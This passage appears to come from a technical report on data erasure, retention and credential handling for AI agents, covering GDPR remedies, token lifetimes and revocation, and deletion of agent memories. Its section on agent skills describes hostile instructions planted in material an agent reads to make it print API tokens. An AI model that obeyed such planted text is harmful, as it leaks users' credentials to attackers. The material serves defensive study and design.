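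Data protection authorities have wider powers. The EDPB says that when a company has developed a model with unlawfully processed personal data, a regulator can fine it, temporarily restrict the processing, or order it to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, the regulator can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The measure must be proportionate. The regulator may weigh the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the infringement, the amount of data, whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible, and whether the company could correct the problem another way, such as by retraining.

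Good lineage records can therefore limit how much a company loses. If a developer can show that 40,000 unlawful records came from one supplier and went into one fine-tuned adapter, a regulator can order the erasure of just those records and that adapter. If the developer mixed the records into a large dataset without noting their source, it can't offer to erase only the unlawful part.

An order against the developer may also affect companies that use its model. The EDPB distinguishes three situations. If the developer continues to use a model that retains the data, an order to delete the data would in principle prevent that later use. If another company deploys such a model, regulators should ask whether that company checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court had already found an infringement. If the developer truly anonymised the model before anyone deployed it, and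 running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to that use and the earlier breach should not make it unlawful. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to claim anonymity, so regulators have reason to test the claim.

It is hard to tell how often a power takes effect just from knowing that it exists. Xu and colleagues mention that Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 and that OpenAI later had the decision set aside in court.

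### When a copy has to be kept

A company can be legally required both to delete a record and to keep it. Suppose a newspaper sues a chat provider because the provider's model reproduces the newspaper's articles. Conversations that show the model doing this are evidence, and a court may order the provider to preserve them. If a user then asks the provider to erase one of them, the GDPR's exception for legal claims can allow the provider to keep it. The exception for legal obligations can also apply if EU or national law imposes the duty to preserve the conversation.

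The exception covers data the provider needs for the claim, and applying it that narrowly makes the conflict easier to manage. The provider can move the preserved chats to a separate store, limit access to the lawyers and engineers who need them, stop using them for training or personalisation, and record which order prevents their deletion. It can then handle other users' deletion requests as usual. If the order covers every conversation, the provider can't narrow what it keeps, and the exposure window for all of them lasts at least until the order ends.

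A chat may disappear from the user's screen on the same day whether the provider deletes it or only hides it. If the provider hides a chat it must preserve and reports it as "deleted", the report is false because the record still exists. The provider could accurately say that the chat is no longer visible or in use, that a legal order requires the provider to keep it, and that the provider will delete it once the order ends.

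### From a deleted chat to the last backup

Retention policies usually set several periods that start from different events. Some start when the user sends a message, others when the user deletes it, and the period for a cache entry may start when the system last used it. An advertised period such as "30 days" means little unless the policy states when it starts and which copies it covers.

In a hypothetical case, a user pastes a medical letter into a provider's chat on 1 March. On 10 March she deletes the chat and asks for erasure.

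| Copy | Retention rule | Gone on |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt cache | 1 hour after last use | 1 March |
| Chat history | 14 days after deletion, in case the user changes her mind | 24 March |
| Request log | 30 days after the message | 31 March |
| Nightly backups of the chat history | 35 days after each backup | 27 April |
| Copy for safety review, if an automated filter flagged the chat | 365 days after the flag | 1 March of the next year |

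The provider purges the chat from its live database on 24 March, but the backup from the night of 23 March still contains it. That backup expires 35 days later, on 27 April. If no filter flagged the chat, the provider's part of the exposure window ends that day, 48 days after the user pressed "delete". The one-month deadline for a response falls on 10 April, when the log is already gone but the backups still exist. An honest reply on that date would give 27 April as the day the last copy expires.

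A flag changes the result far more than any other rule. It keeps a copy for 356 days after the deletion, so shortening the backup period from 35 days to 7 would not change when the window ends.

Now suppose a court orders the provider on 20 March to preserve its chat history, and lifts the order on 30 September. The provider can't carry out the purge planned for 24 March. If it purges the chat on the day the order ends, the last backup containing the chat dates from 29 September and expires 35 days later, on 3 November. The window grows from 48 days to 238.

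Restoring a backup can also bring back a deleted chat. If the live database fails on 15 April and the provider restores the copy from 20 March, the medical letter returns. To prevent this, the provider can keep a list of deletion requests that identifies each chat by number, without its text, and reapply the list after every restore.

The table covers only the provider's own data stores, and so does a promise of "zero data retention" if it means that the provider discards prompts and replies once it has answered. The customer's software may still save the whole conversation, and a tool that the model called may keep whatever it received. The promise may also exclude caches, flagged content or some of the provider's products, so its terms are worth checking before relying on it.

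If the provider copied the chat into a training dataset on 5 March, deleting it from the chat history on 10 March leaves that copy in place, and a training run that starts on 12 March may encode the letter in the model's weights. The EDPB suggests, among other measures, leaving a reasonable interval between collecting a training dataset and using it, so that people have time to exercise their rights. With a 60-day interval, this provider could not have used the dataset before 4 May. That would have left time to delete the letter from the dataset, which is easier than removing it from a trained model.

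## Giving AI agents credentials that expire

Unlike a home address, a credential can be issued with an expiry date. Before setting that date, a developer has to decide where to keep the credential, what it will permit and who can use it. The developer also needs a way to cancel it early if something goes wrong.

### Keeping the credential out of the model's context

Credentials often reach the context window by accident, through debugging code that a developer wrote. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, looked for such leaks in agent skills, which are downloadable packages of plain-language instructions and scripts for a particular task, such as reading a Google calendar. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills that were on SkillsMP, a public marketplace, on 12 February 2026. They used keyword searches and code analysis to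 narrow the sample to 3,156 candidates. They then gave each candidate fake credentials and ran it in an isolated container, three times with an ordinary request and three times with hostile instructions planted in material the skill would read. Three of the researchers reviewed the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously.

The researchers confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these, 83 were malicious. The other 437 leaked through carelessness, and the researchers counted 1,371 vulnerabilities in them. Debug logging accounted for 1,007 of these, or 73.5%. Typically, a developer adds a command that prints a token during testing and forgets to remove it. In an ordinary program, the token would appear on the screen of whoever ran it, but agent software captures printed output and puts it in the context window, where an attacker can get the model to repeat it. One skill for Google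 Workspace printed both an access token and the refresh token that could be exchanged for new access tokens.

Debug logging affected 352 skills, about 2% of the sample, so the 73.5% is its share of careless mistakes, not the risk of installing a random skill. The study may have missed some leaks, because its detailed code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and didn't follow a secret from one variable to another.

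Another common mistake was writing a credential directly into a skill's files, which Chen and colleagues found in 107 skills. About 72% of these cases had signs of AI-assisted development in their history, but it's hard to say whether AI tools made the mistake more likely without knowing how common such signs are among skills that don't leak. After the researchers reported the leaks, developers fixed 91.6% of these cases, but the removed credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are other people's independent copies of the repositories. Deleting a credential from the original doesn't delete it from the forks, so the owner of a leaked key still has to revoke it.

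Chen and colleagues recommend that agent software strip recognisable credentials from printed output before the model receives it. Such a filter is cheap, though it will miss formats it doesn't know. A stronger approach is to keep the credential out of everything the agent can read, including its files and settings. The vault that Kenney and colleagues describe does this by adding the credential to a request after the request has left the agent:

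1. An administrator stores a key in the vault and creates a connector. This is a record with a name, the address of the service the key is for, and the place in a request where the key belongs.
2. The agent receives the connector's name but not the key.
3. The model writes code that requests something from the service, such as a list of open bug reports. The code sends the request without a key.
4. Software outside the agent's sandbox (the isolated environment where its code runs) compares the request's destination with the address in the connector.
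5. If they match, this software adds the key and forwards the request. A request to any other address goes out without the key.
6. The service's reply goes back to the agent.

An attacker who plants instructions in a web page can then make the agent send requests, but can't make it print a key it doesn't have. The service's reply can still leak the key if it quotes the request, so the software outside the sandbox also has to remove keys from replies and logs.

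Kenney and colleagues tested their company's vault with 16 probes on 27 September 2026. They wrote down the expected result of each probe in advance, and all 16 results matched. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code that sent it contained no key. The researchers found no key in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, which are settings that programs can read, or at 12 file locations where software commonly stores credentials. They sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none returned a key. OpenAI's service, which the connector didn't cover, rejected a request because it carried no authentication. The GitHub result matters most for interpreting the others, because a vault that never attached a key would have passed the other tests too.

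A second connector, for economic data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, didn't work because its settings put the key in a request header, while the service requires it in the web address. The key didn't leak, and the researchers scored this failure separately from the 16 probes. However, they demonstrated working access with a hidden key for only one connector.

The test was small, and the researchers ran it on their own company's account. They didn't try to redirect a request from the approved service to another one, or to simulate an attacker who had taken over the approved service. They also didn't verify how the vault encrypts or deletes the keys it stores. The results are reasonable evidence that the design can work, but not that it works reliably for other customers and services.

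A vault also puts many keys in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite a June 2024 incident in which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to secrets users had stored with it and advised them to replace their credentials. If the vault stops working, every agent that depends on it also stops working.

### Narrowing what the credential permits

A vault authenticates a harmful request the same way as a useful one. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats on a scale up to 25, before and after adding their vault. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgements about their employer's product, so the small drop is more convincing than the large one.

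An agent with excess permissions can do damage before even a short-lived token expires. Suppose an agent only needs to read customer records, but its token also lets it delete them. At ten deletions a second, the agent could delete 1,200 records before a two-minute token expires.

OAuth tokens carry permissions called scopes, which are labels such as "files:read". The Model Context Protocol (MCP) relies on OAuth for connections over the web, and its current specification dates from 28 July 2026. Under MCP's *Authorization* (2026), a server that receives a request without a token should reply with the scopes the request needs, and the client (the agent's side of the connection) should ask for only those. If the agent later tries to write a file, the server refuses and names the missing scope. The client can then request a new token that includes it, which is called step-up authorization.

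Step-up authorization lets an agent start with few permissions, but they can accumulate. When the client requests a new scope, it also requests its earlier ones again so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. An agent that writes one file at the start of a long session may therefore be able to write files until the session ends. Giving each stage of the work its own token avoids this, but means sending more requests to the issuer.

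MCP also limits where a token works. The client must name the server it wants the token for, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that a server must not pass a client's token to another service. If a calendar server needs to contact a mail service, it must obtain a separate token. These rules make it harder for a dishonest or hacked server to reuse its clients' tokens elsewhere.

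These rules don't apply to every agent, because authorization is optional in MCP. Under the specification, local servers, which run as programs on the user's own computer, should take credentials from the environment instead. Scripts in agent skills can often read that environment too.

Even a narrow scope may allow too much, since a token that permits refunds usually permits any number of them. Kenney and colleagues recommend that ordinary software, not the model, check the destination, type and volume of each request. They would also require a person's approval for transfers, deletions and bulk exports. Approval slows the agent down, so it makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo.

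### Binding the credential to its holder

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. A sender-bound token works only with a private key that the legitimate client holds. WorkOS, which sells login software, describes one such method, Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which became a standard in September 2023. The client creates a private key and a matching public key. When it requests a token, it proves that it holds the private key, and the issuer ties the token to the public key. For every later request, the client signs a new message that includes the time, the address and the type of request, and the service checks the signature with the public key. A thief who has only the token can't produce the signature, and a signature copied from an old request won't work for a different request.

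The protection from sender binding depends on where the client keeps its private key. If the key is in a file next to the token, someone who breaks into the machine can copy both. A security chip that never releases the key prevents that, although an intruder might still use the chip for as long as they control the machine. Sender binding also doesn't stop prompt injection, because the agent signs the attacker's request with the right key.

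MCP requires each token to name its intended server, which stops a thief from using it at other servers. But MCP clients send tokens in the ordinary bearer format, so unless a developer adds sender binding, anyone with a stolen token can use it at the named server until it expires.

### Choosing a lifetime

OAuth uses two kinds of token so that access tokens can be short-lived without making the user log in every few minutes. The client sends an access token with each request to a service, but sends a refresh token only to the issuer, to get a new access token. An access token might last 15 minutes and a refresh token several months. MCP's security rules recommend short-lived access tokens, since attackers may find copies in a client's storage or a server's logs.

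The refresh token then becomes the more valuable token to steal. The IETF, which publishes the OAuth standards, warns in its security guidance that a refresh token represents all the access a user has granted to a client. Some clients, such as an app on a user's laptop, can't reliably keep a secret that proves their identity. The IETF requires issuers to either bind these clients' refresh tokens to the sender or rotate them, and MCP requires rotation.

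With rotation, the issuer hands out a new refresh token at every exchange and cancels the old one. Suppose a thief copies an agent's refresh token and exchanges it at 10:00, and the agent presents the same token at 10:10. The issuer can't tell which of the two is the thief, so it also revokes the replacement it issued at 10:00, and the agent needs the user's permission again. The thief could get new access tokens during those ten minutes, and the last of them may keep working for a short time after the revocation.

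Rotation detects a theft only if the thief and the agent both use the token. If the company has stopped running the agent, the thief can keep exchanging tokens without causing a conflict. The IETF also recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period of inactivity, but the thief's exchanges count as activity. Rotation can also lock out a legitimate agent. If the agent crashes after the issuer replaces its token but before it saves the new one, it will present the old one when it restarts.

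For access tokens, the main question is how much longer than the task they should last. Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, considers 100 agents that complete 1,000 rounds of two-minute tasks a day with 15-minute tokens. Each token remains usable for 13 minutes after its task has ended, which gives

100,000 tasks × 13 minutes = 1,300,000 minutes ≈ 21,700 hours a day

or about 900 working tokens at any moment that nobody needs any more. (One agent can't fit 1,000 two-minute tasks into a day, because they would take more than 33 hours. The work would need about 139 agents, but the total depends only on the number of tasks.)

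This total gives a token for weather forecasts the same weight as one for bank transfers. It also leaves out a drawback of shorter-lived tokens, which are more likely to expire before the work is done. Clock drift is one cause, because the issuer writes an expiry time into the token and the service compares it with its own clock. The table shows what happens to a two-minute task if the service's clock is 30 seconds fast.

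| Token lifetime | Time left after the task | Unused hours a day for 100,000 tasks | Actual lifetime with the fast clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 21,667 | 14.5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 5,000 | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1 minute | 1,667 | 2.5 minutes |
| 2 minutes | None | 0 | 1.5 minutes, so the task fails |

Outages at the issuer are a bigger problem. If agents renew their 15-minute tokens when five minutes remain, they can keep working through an outage of up to five minutes. If they renew two-minute tokens when 30 seconds remain, some will start to fail after 30 seconds.

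GitGuardian warns that a failed credential renewal can leave a task half done. An agent might charge a customer's card, lose access before it records the order, and charge the card again when it restarts. The developer can prevent the second charge by giving each payment a unique number, so that the payment service recognises the repeat. Some teams respond to unreliable renewals by keeping a long-lived key in reserve. If that key leaks, an attacker can use it for a long time, which is the risk short-lived tokens are meant to prevent.

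GitGuardian suggests that credentials last 5 to 15 minutes for assistants that work with a user present, and 15 to 60 minutes for routine background jobs. For autonomous work that runs for hours, it accepts lifetimes of one to six hours for some stages, but considers it more important to give each stage a separate credential with few permissions. These are a vendor's rules of thumb, not experimental findings, and a company can improve on them by measuring its own tasks. If 95% of tasks finish within four minutes and the systems' clocks agree to within 30 seconds, a five-minute token will cover nearly all of them.

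The remaining tasks can renew their tokens. Artis, who promotes his own credential design, uses a default lifetime of five minutes and allows a limited number of renewals, none of which can add permissions. Without that limit, an agent could keep renewing forever and would in practice have permanent access.

Replacing permanent keys brings the largest gain. GitGuardian calculates that a 90-day key lasts 8,640 times as long as a 15-minute token, whereas shortening a token from 15 minutes to 5 only divides its lifetime by three. A company with a few old keys and thousands of 15-minute tokens should probably replace the keys before it shortens the tokens.

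### Planning revocation

If an operator discovers that a token has been stolen, waiting for it to expire may take too long. How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how the service checks tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs. In the first, the token is a handle, a reference that has no meaning by itself. The service checks the handle with the issuer at every request, so a revoked handle stops working the next time it is used. In the second, the token lists its own permissions and expiry time and carries the issuer's digital signature, so the service can check it without contacting the issuer.

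A self-contained token can keep working after the issuer has revoked it. Suppose the issuer signs a 15-minute token at 10:00 and an administrator disables the agent's account at 10:03. The service finds a valid signature and an expiry time of 10:15, so it accepts the token for another 12 minutes. As API Evangelist (2026) points out, the signature proves that a trusted issuer made the statement, but not that the issuer still authorizes anyone to act on it. Sender binding doesn't help, because the agent that should lose access holds the private key.

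To end access before 10:15, the service needs newer information than the token contains. It could download a list of revoked tokens every minute, and the agent would lose access by about 10:04. It could also check every request with the issuer, but that would delay each request, and an outage at the issuer would stop every agent. A service could instead rely on the signature for ordinary reading and check with the issuer only before a payment or a deletion.

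The OAuth revocation standard requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. If an issuer can't revoke access tokens, revoking the refresh token prevents renewals, but the current access token still works until it expires. Operators should find out before an emergency whether their issuer can revoke access tokens.

A success message from the issuer doesn't prove revocation either, because the issuer sends the same success code whether it has revoked a working token or received a string that was never valid. An operator who pastes in the wrong token during an incident will see "success" while the stolen one still works. A better test is to try the stolen token on a harmless request to more than one server, since Lodderstedt and colleagues note that a revocation may reach some servers later than others.

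The operator also has to find all the tokens involved, which is harder if the agent has delegated work to other agents. Artis recommends that an issuer be able to revoke a single token or all the tokens for an agent, a task or a chain of delegation, and that the revocation spread in under 30 seconds. He presents this as a feature of his design and gives no measurements.

Revocation across several companies is less developed. IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), still a draft, proposes a common way for a company's login provider to tell other services to revoke a user's tokens. An MCP extension, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes as stable, lets a company grant access to MCP servers through its own login system, which should at least make it easier to see which connections exist. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, a security vendor's review of the July release, notes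 that the specification still doesn't cover delegation between agents or audit records, so companies have to arrange these themselves.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In 2025, attackers used stolen tokens that customers had issued months earlier so that Drift, an AI chat agent, could access their systems. Salesloft, the company that runs Drift, stored the tokens so that the agent could work with services such as Salesforce and Google Workspace. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, reports that the attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, then reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. In August they used the tokens to get into the systems of more than 700 organisations, where they took business contacts, Salesforce data and internal API keys. Their requests looked legitimate because the tokens were valid.

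Kolhe, who works for Okta, which sells identity management, uses the Drift case to illustrate access that continues after the reason for it has ended. He imagines an agent with a 90-day token whose task ends on day 10. An employee leaves on day 30, and on day 45 the agent reads customer data. The service accepts the request because the token is still valid. Some of the tokens stolen in the Drift case presumably still had a purpose, because customers were still using the product. Others may have belonged to connections that nobody used any more. Kolhe doesn't report how many there were of each.

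Shorter-lived access tokens might not have stopped the attackers. Kolhe doesn't distinguish between access and refresh tokens, and anyone who steals a refresh token can obtain new access tokens until somebody revokes it. Rotation would have exposed the theft only where Drift was still using the same token. Sender binding would have helped if Salesloft had kept the private keys outside the environment the attackers entered. Narrower scopes would have reduced how much data the attackers could take.

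A simpler remedy for unused connections is for customers to disconnect them, but someone has to remember that they exist. A safer default is to give each connection a fixed end date, after which it stops working unless the customer confirms that it is still needed. Unlike an inactivity limit, a fixed end date applies even if a thief keeps renewing access.

Revoking Drift's tokens didn't disable the stolen API keys, so each affected customer had to work out which keys the attackers had found in its data and replace them one by one.

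## Deleting what an agent has stored and rewritten

Most of what an agent remembers about its user can't be revoked the way an API key can. If the user asks the agent to forget something, the operator has to delete every copy, and the agent may have written many of them.

### How one message becomes several memories

Each time new messages arrive, memory software for agents, such as the open-source package mem0, searches its stored memories for related ones. It gives the new messages and related memories to a language model, usually with a few other recent messages. The model then writes new memories, such as a one-line fact or a summary of the conversation, and the software saves each with an embedding so that later searches can find it. Because the model reads old memories while writing new ones, a detail can pass from a message into a summary and then into another.

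*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who mentions her new door code, 74200, in a message to her assistant. At the end of the day, the agent summarises her messages and also saves the code as a one-line fact. The following week, it uses the summary to write a profile of her. If Alice asks the agent to forget her message and the software deletes only the message, the code remains in the fact, the summary and the profile.

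To measure how often this happens, the researchers planted 71 such secrets in ten long conversations and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, write the memories. It copied 60 of the secrets exactly into at least one memory. An even smaller model from the same family did so for 14 of 35 secrets.

Commercial assistants can fail in a similar way. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows a conversation in which ChatGPT, asked to forget a fact, mentions it in its next reply. In another, a user removes a fact from Copilot's "Saved memories", but Copilot still finds it in the chat history. Gemini lets users delete single prompts, but its replies to them can still reveal the information. These individual demonstrations show that the failure occurs, but not how often.

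### What stays on the disk

A memory that the agent can no longer find may still be in the operator's files. SQLite, a widely used database, normally marks a deleted row's space as free without erasing the contents, so the text remains until new data overwrites it.

Ameur and colleagues gave mem0 six messages, two of which contained secrets, and it wrote 11 memories. They searched for the topics to be forgotten and deleted the three memories that matched. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still readable in mem0's files. One reason is that mem0's delete command copies the deleted memory's text into a history table.

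Vector stores can also keep data after it is deleted. Many use an index called HNSW, which links each embedding to its nearest neighbours. Removing an embedding would break links that searches rely on, so the software usually hides it instead. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored 5,000 Wikipedia passages in the vector database ChromaDB and deleted 500. The database returned nothing for the deleted passages, but the researchers could still read all 500 embeddings from the index file.

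They then used Vec2Text, a model that turns embeddings back into approximate text. It recovered 25.5% of people's names and 46.4% of places from the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies. Some of these might have come from similar passages that were still live, so they also tested 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere else, and recovered names or places from nine of them. On hospital notes full of shorthand, Vec2Text recovered almost nothing, but an attacker who copies the index today could try a better model later.

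This attack requires access to the files, for instance through a stolen backup. Backups keep all of these leftovers until they expire under the operator's retention policy.

### What audits recovered

An agent may still reveal deleted information from its live memories to someone who can only ask it questions. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents. One agent received an invented secret, summarised its messages and deleted the message containing the secret. The other went through the same steps with a harmless message. The researchers then asked both agents for the secret.

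With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the exposed agent gave the exact secret in 136 of 200 cases, and in 128 of another 200 that used different templates and vocabulary. The agent that had not seen the secret never gave it, so guessing and general knowledge don't explain the result.

Real products may leak more or less than these two thirds, because the "summary" in this benchmark was the old messages joined word for word, so the complete secret was usually still in the text the model read. The main exception was the quarter of cases in which the secret was split across messages, and the model recovered none of those. In the remaining cases, it recovered 91% of the secrets in the first set and 85% in the second.

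However, splitting a secret doesn't reliably protect it. In a further experiment, the memory held a code's three parts in separate records, along with the rule for joining them. Three models rebuilt between 62% and 99% of the codes, depending on the model and the set. No complete code was left in memory, so a search for one would have found nothing.

The audit also showed how a test can miss a leak. Two of the models scored zero when the requested answer format didn't match what the scoring software could read, but their replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases. An auditor should therefore search the raw replies too.

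Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested six existing memory systems with 135 realistic user requests to forget something. They ran each conversation a second time without the requests, so that a system got no credit for forgetting a fact it had never stored. Their questions checked whether the system had forgotten the fact, kept unrelated memories, could learn a similar new fact, and resisted tricks such as role play. No system passed more than 1.5% of requests end to end, and most passed none. This standard is demanding, because a system must forget the right thing and keep everything else. Some systems left the information recoverable by simple attacks, and others deleted far more than the user had asked.

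A secret can also survive in messages that never state it. Suppose a user tells an assistant that their company has hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife, then asks it to forget this. Other messages, taken together, still reveal the secret because they mention a contract with the firm, a filing that names its owner, a dinner with the owner and her husband, and the husband's job title.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCUT*, wrote 456 secrets of this kind into fifteen long conversations, with about eight pieces of evidence for each. They tested three memory systems (MemoryBank, Nemori and LightMem) and two plain stores that keep every message word for word, each with four language models. After deletion they asked a multiple-choice question about the secret in two ways. For "native recovery", the model had to rely on the memory system's own search. For "residual recovery",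 the researchers gave the model all the surviving evidence directly. They compared three deletion strategies:

- Delete the message that states the secret and everything derived from it.
- Also delete the ten messages that best match the deletion request.
- Delete ten messages that a language model picks from the twenty best matches, instead of the top ten.

The ranges below cover the four models.

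| Memory design | Residual recovery, first strategy | Second | Third | Native recovery, third strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryBank | 93–99% | 81–86% | 72–76% | 13–17% |
| Nemori | 85–94% | 65–69% | 52–57% | 25–33% |
| LightMem | 89–94% | 48–58% | 39–43% | 20–23% |
| Plain store, searched by message | 96–99% | 59–62% | 41–46% | 8–11% |
| Plain store, searched by session | 97–99% | 71–74% | 54–64% | 4–11% |

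An operator who only questioned the agent would greatly overestimate how much it had forgotten. With MemoryBank, after the third strategy, the agent's own search led to the secret in at most 17% of cases, but the surviving evidence still revealed more than 70% of the secrets.

The main difficulty was finding the evidence. The software looked for messages that resembled the deletion request, but a filing that names a firm's owner doesn't resemble a request about the finance chief. The twenty best matches contained only about half the evidence for a secret. In a smaller test on 144 secrets, deleting all twenty still left 43% to 72% of the secrets recoverable. Letting the model choose its ten deletions from sixty candidates instead of twenty lowered the share still recoverable by 12.5 to 23.9 percentage points. An operator therefore gains more by searching more widely than by deleting more of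 the first results.

Residual recovery is a severe test because the attacker doesn't have to find the evidence among thousands of messages. Zhang and colleagues also designed the secrets to leave such evidence, and nobody has measured how often ordinary conversations leave it.

### Following the lineage

Software that records which messages each memory came from can use those records to find derived copies, rather than searching for similar wording. When Saleh and colleagues removed every summary that drew on a deleted message and rebuilt it from the remaining messages, recovery of the deleted information fell to zero. But their benchmark had complete records of each memory's sources, which real systems often lack.

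A system also needs a rule for what counts as a source. DeLLM, the system that Ohrimenko built, counts everything in the model's context when it wrote a reply. The messages to delete along with a message m are then

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every reply m′ that had m in its context

Suppose a user writes "I live in Paris" in message 1. The model's input included this message when it generated replies 2, 4 and 8, but not when it generated reply 6. Deleting message 1 therefore also removes replies 2, 4 and 8. DeLLM finds these replies by following the arrows in a provenance graph, which has a node for every message and an arrow from each message to the replies that used it.

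This rule works badly with ordinary chat software, which shows the model the latest exchange every time. Each reply depends on the one before it, so deleting one message removes every later reply. DeLLM avoids this by retrieving at most five past messages for each reply, chosen for their similarity to the user's question.

Ohrimenko tested DeLLM with 100 invented users, each of whom shared ten facts and later asked the assistant to remove one. With OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano, an ordinary assistant that kept the whole conversation still answered 96% of questions about the removed facts. DeLLM answered 2.5%, close to the 1% the model answered with no memory, and it still answered every question about the other facts. In another test, asking an ordinary assistant to forget a fact raised its score on questions about that fact from 89% to 95%. Ohrimenko suggests this happened because the request repeated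 the fact closer to the later question.

A method tested against DeLLM deleted every message whose meaning was close enough to the deletion request. To remove as much as DeLLM did, it had to accept such weak matches that the share of correct answers about the remaining facts fell from 100% to 25.8%.

DeLLM tracks how the model's replies depend on earlier messages, but not how a user's own messages relate to each other. Deleting a user's message about Paris therefore won't remove another that says "I usually run next to river Seine". DeLLM may also mark messages as unavailable instead of erasing them, which stops the model from using them but leaves the text on disk.

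*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) proposes taking every affected memory out of service before rebuilding whatever the surviving sources allow. Otherwise, the agent could keep using an old summary, or write a new memory from it, during the repair.

This only works if the system recorded its sources. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, warns that summarizing old memories may destroy the record of where they came from, which a deletion would need to follow. An operator can then fall back on dates, since only memories written after Alice sent her door code could have come from that message.

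A session that is still running needs a different treatment, because its cache holds calculations based on everything the model has read so far. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, return the agent to the point just before the secret arrived and replay the later steps without it. If the agent has taken T steps and the secret arrived at step τ, they prove that exact removal requires repeating at least

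T − τ + 1 steps

unless the system can trace the secret's effect on each piece of text. For a secret that arrived at step 900 of 1,000, that means 101 steps, but for one that arrived at step 10 it means 991.

### Destroying keys instead of copies

An operator can use lineage to find which memories to delete, but the deleted text may remain in free database space and backups. With cryptographic erasure, the operator encrypts the data from the start and destroys the key on deletion, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. In the earlier online shop example, the customer's address stayed in the backups until day 35. If the shop had encrypted the address and destroyed the only key on day 0, the backups would have stopped exposing it that day.

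Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting each batch of embeddings in a vector store with its own key, then destroying the key to delete the batch. In their experiment, destroying the key for 500 embeddings took 2.5 milliseconds, and Vec2Text then recovered no personal details. But a summary of the deleted message is a separate item, so it stays readable.

Linera, the system that Ameur and colleagues built, closes this gap by making each memory's key depend on the keys of its parents, the items it was written from:

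1. When a message arrives, Linera computes a key for it from a master secret and a random label.
2. When the agent writes a memory, Linera computes that memory's key from the keys of all its parents, plus a new component from the master secret.
3. It stores the encrypted text, the label and the list of parents, and recomputes keys when it needs them.
4. To forget a message, Linera changes the master secret so that it can no longer produce that message's key.

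For a summary written from n messages, step 2 can be written as

key(summary) = H(key(m₁), key(m₂), …, key(mₙ), new component)

where H is a function that nobody can compute without all of its inputs. When the key to Alice's message is gone, nobody can compute the key to the summary, or to the profile written from the summary. Linera doesn't have to find those memories to make them unreadable. The new component lets a user forget a single wrong memory without losing the messages behind it.

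Step 4 relies on a tree of secret numbers. A one-way function turns the number at the top into two numbers below it, turns each of those into two more, and so on. In a small tree, the eight numbers in the bottom row are the keys to eight messages. To forget message 3, Linera keeps the number above messages 5 to 8, the number above messages 1 and 2, and the key to message 4. It destroys the rest. The three numbers it keeps are enough to recover the other seven keys, but not the key to message 3, because the function can't be run backwards. The real tree has 32 levels below the top, so each request adds at most 32 numbers to store.

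Ameur and colleagues then tried to recover the 71 planted secrets after asking each system to forget them. Their simulated attacker had every file and the current master secret. They counted a planted secret as leaked if the attacker could read it, identify it from its embedding, or find a readable memory that mentioned its topic.

| Deletion method | Secrets leaked, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
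| A separate key for each item or batch | 67 |
| Linera, counting the three most similar items as parents | 13 |
| Linera, counting everything the model saw as parents | 0 |

For the separate keys, every leak came from memories the model had written, and 60 of the 67 secrets were readable word for word. The 13 leaks in the third row revealed only a topic, such as the existence of a door code. These leaks happened because the model sometimes used an item that wasn't among the three most similar. The researchers conclude that an operator who uses this looser rule shouldn't claim to have erased derived data.

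The zero depends on complete lineage records and on destroying the old master secret. A tool that reads memories without Linera recording it would leave gaps in the lineage. If a nightly backup includes the master secret, anyone who obtains yesterday's backup can compute the forgotten keys. Ameur and colleagues suggest keeping the master secret in secure hardware. Chakraborttii and colleagues give another reason, which is that a key deleted from SQLite can stay in free space, as a message can. Linera also leaves the lineage graph unencrypted, so an intruder can see that a forgotten message existed and how many memories came from it.

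### How much else disappears

Counting everything the model saw as a parent erases many memories that merely had the forgotten message in view. If a memory was written from f messages, counting those behind any earlier summaries it used, it survives only if users forget none of them. When users forget a random share p of all messages,

chance of survival ≈ (1 − p)^f

At p = 1%, about 4% of memories written from 4 messages are lost (1 − 0.99⁴), compared with about 63% of memories written from 100 messages (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

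When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, each memory depended on an average of 181.5 messages. Using that average, the formula predicts that 84% of memories are lost. But memories that depend on fewer messages survive more often, so applying the formula to each memory separately predicts a lower loss of 77.2%. The researchers measured 73.0%. The formula assumes that users delete messages at random. Deleting ten messages from one conversation would probably remove fewer memories than deleting ten from different months.

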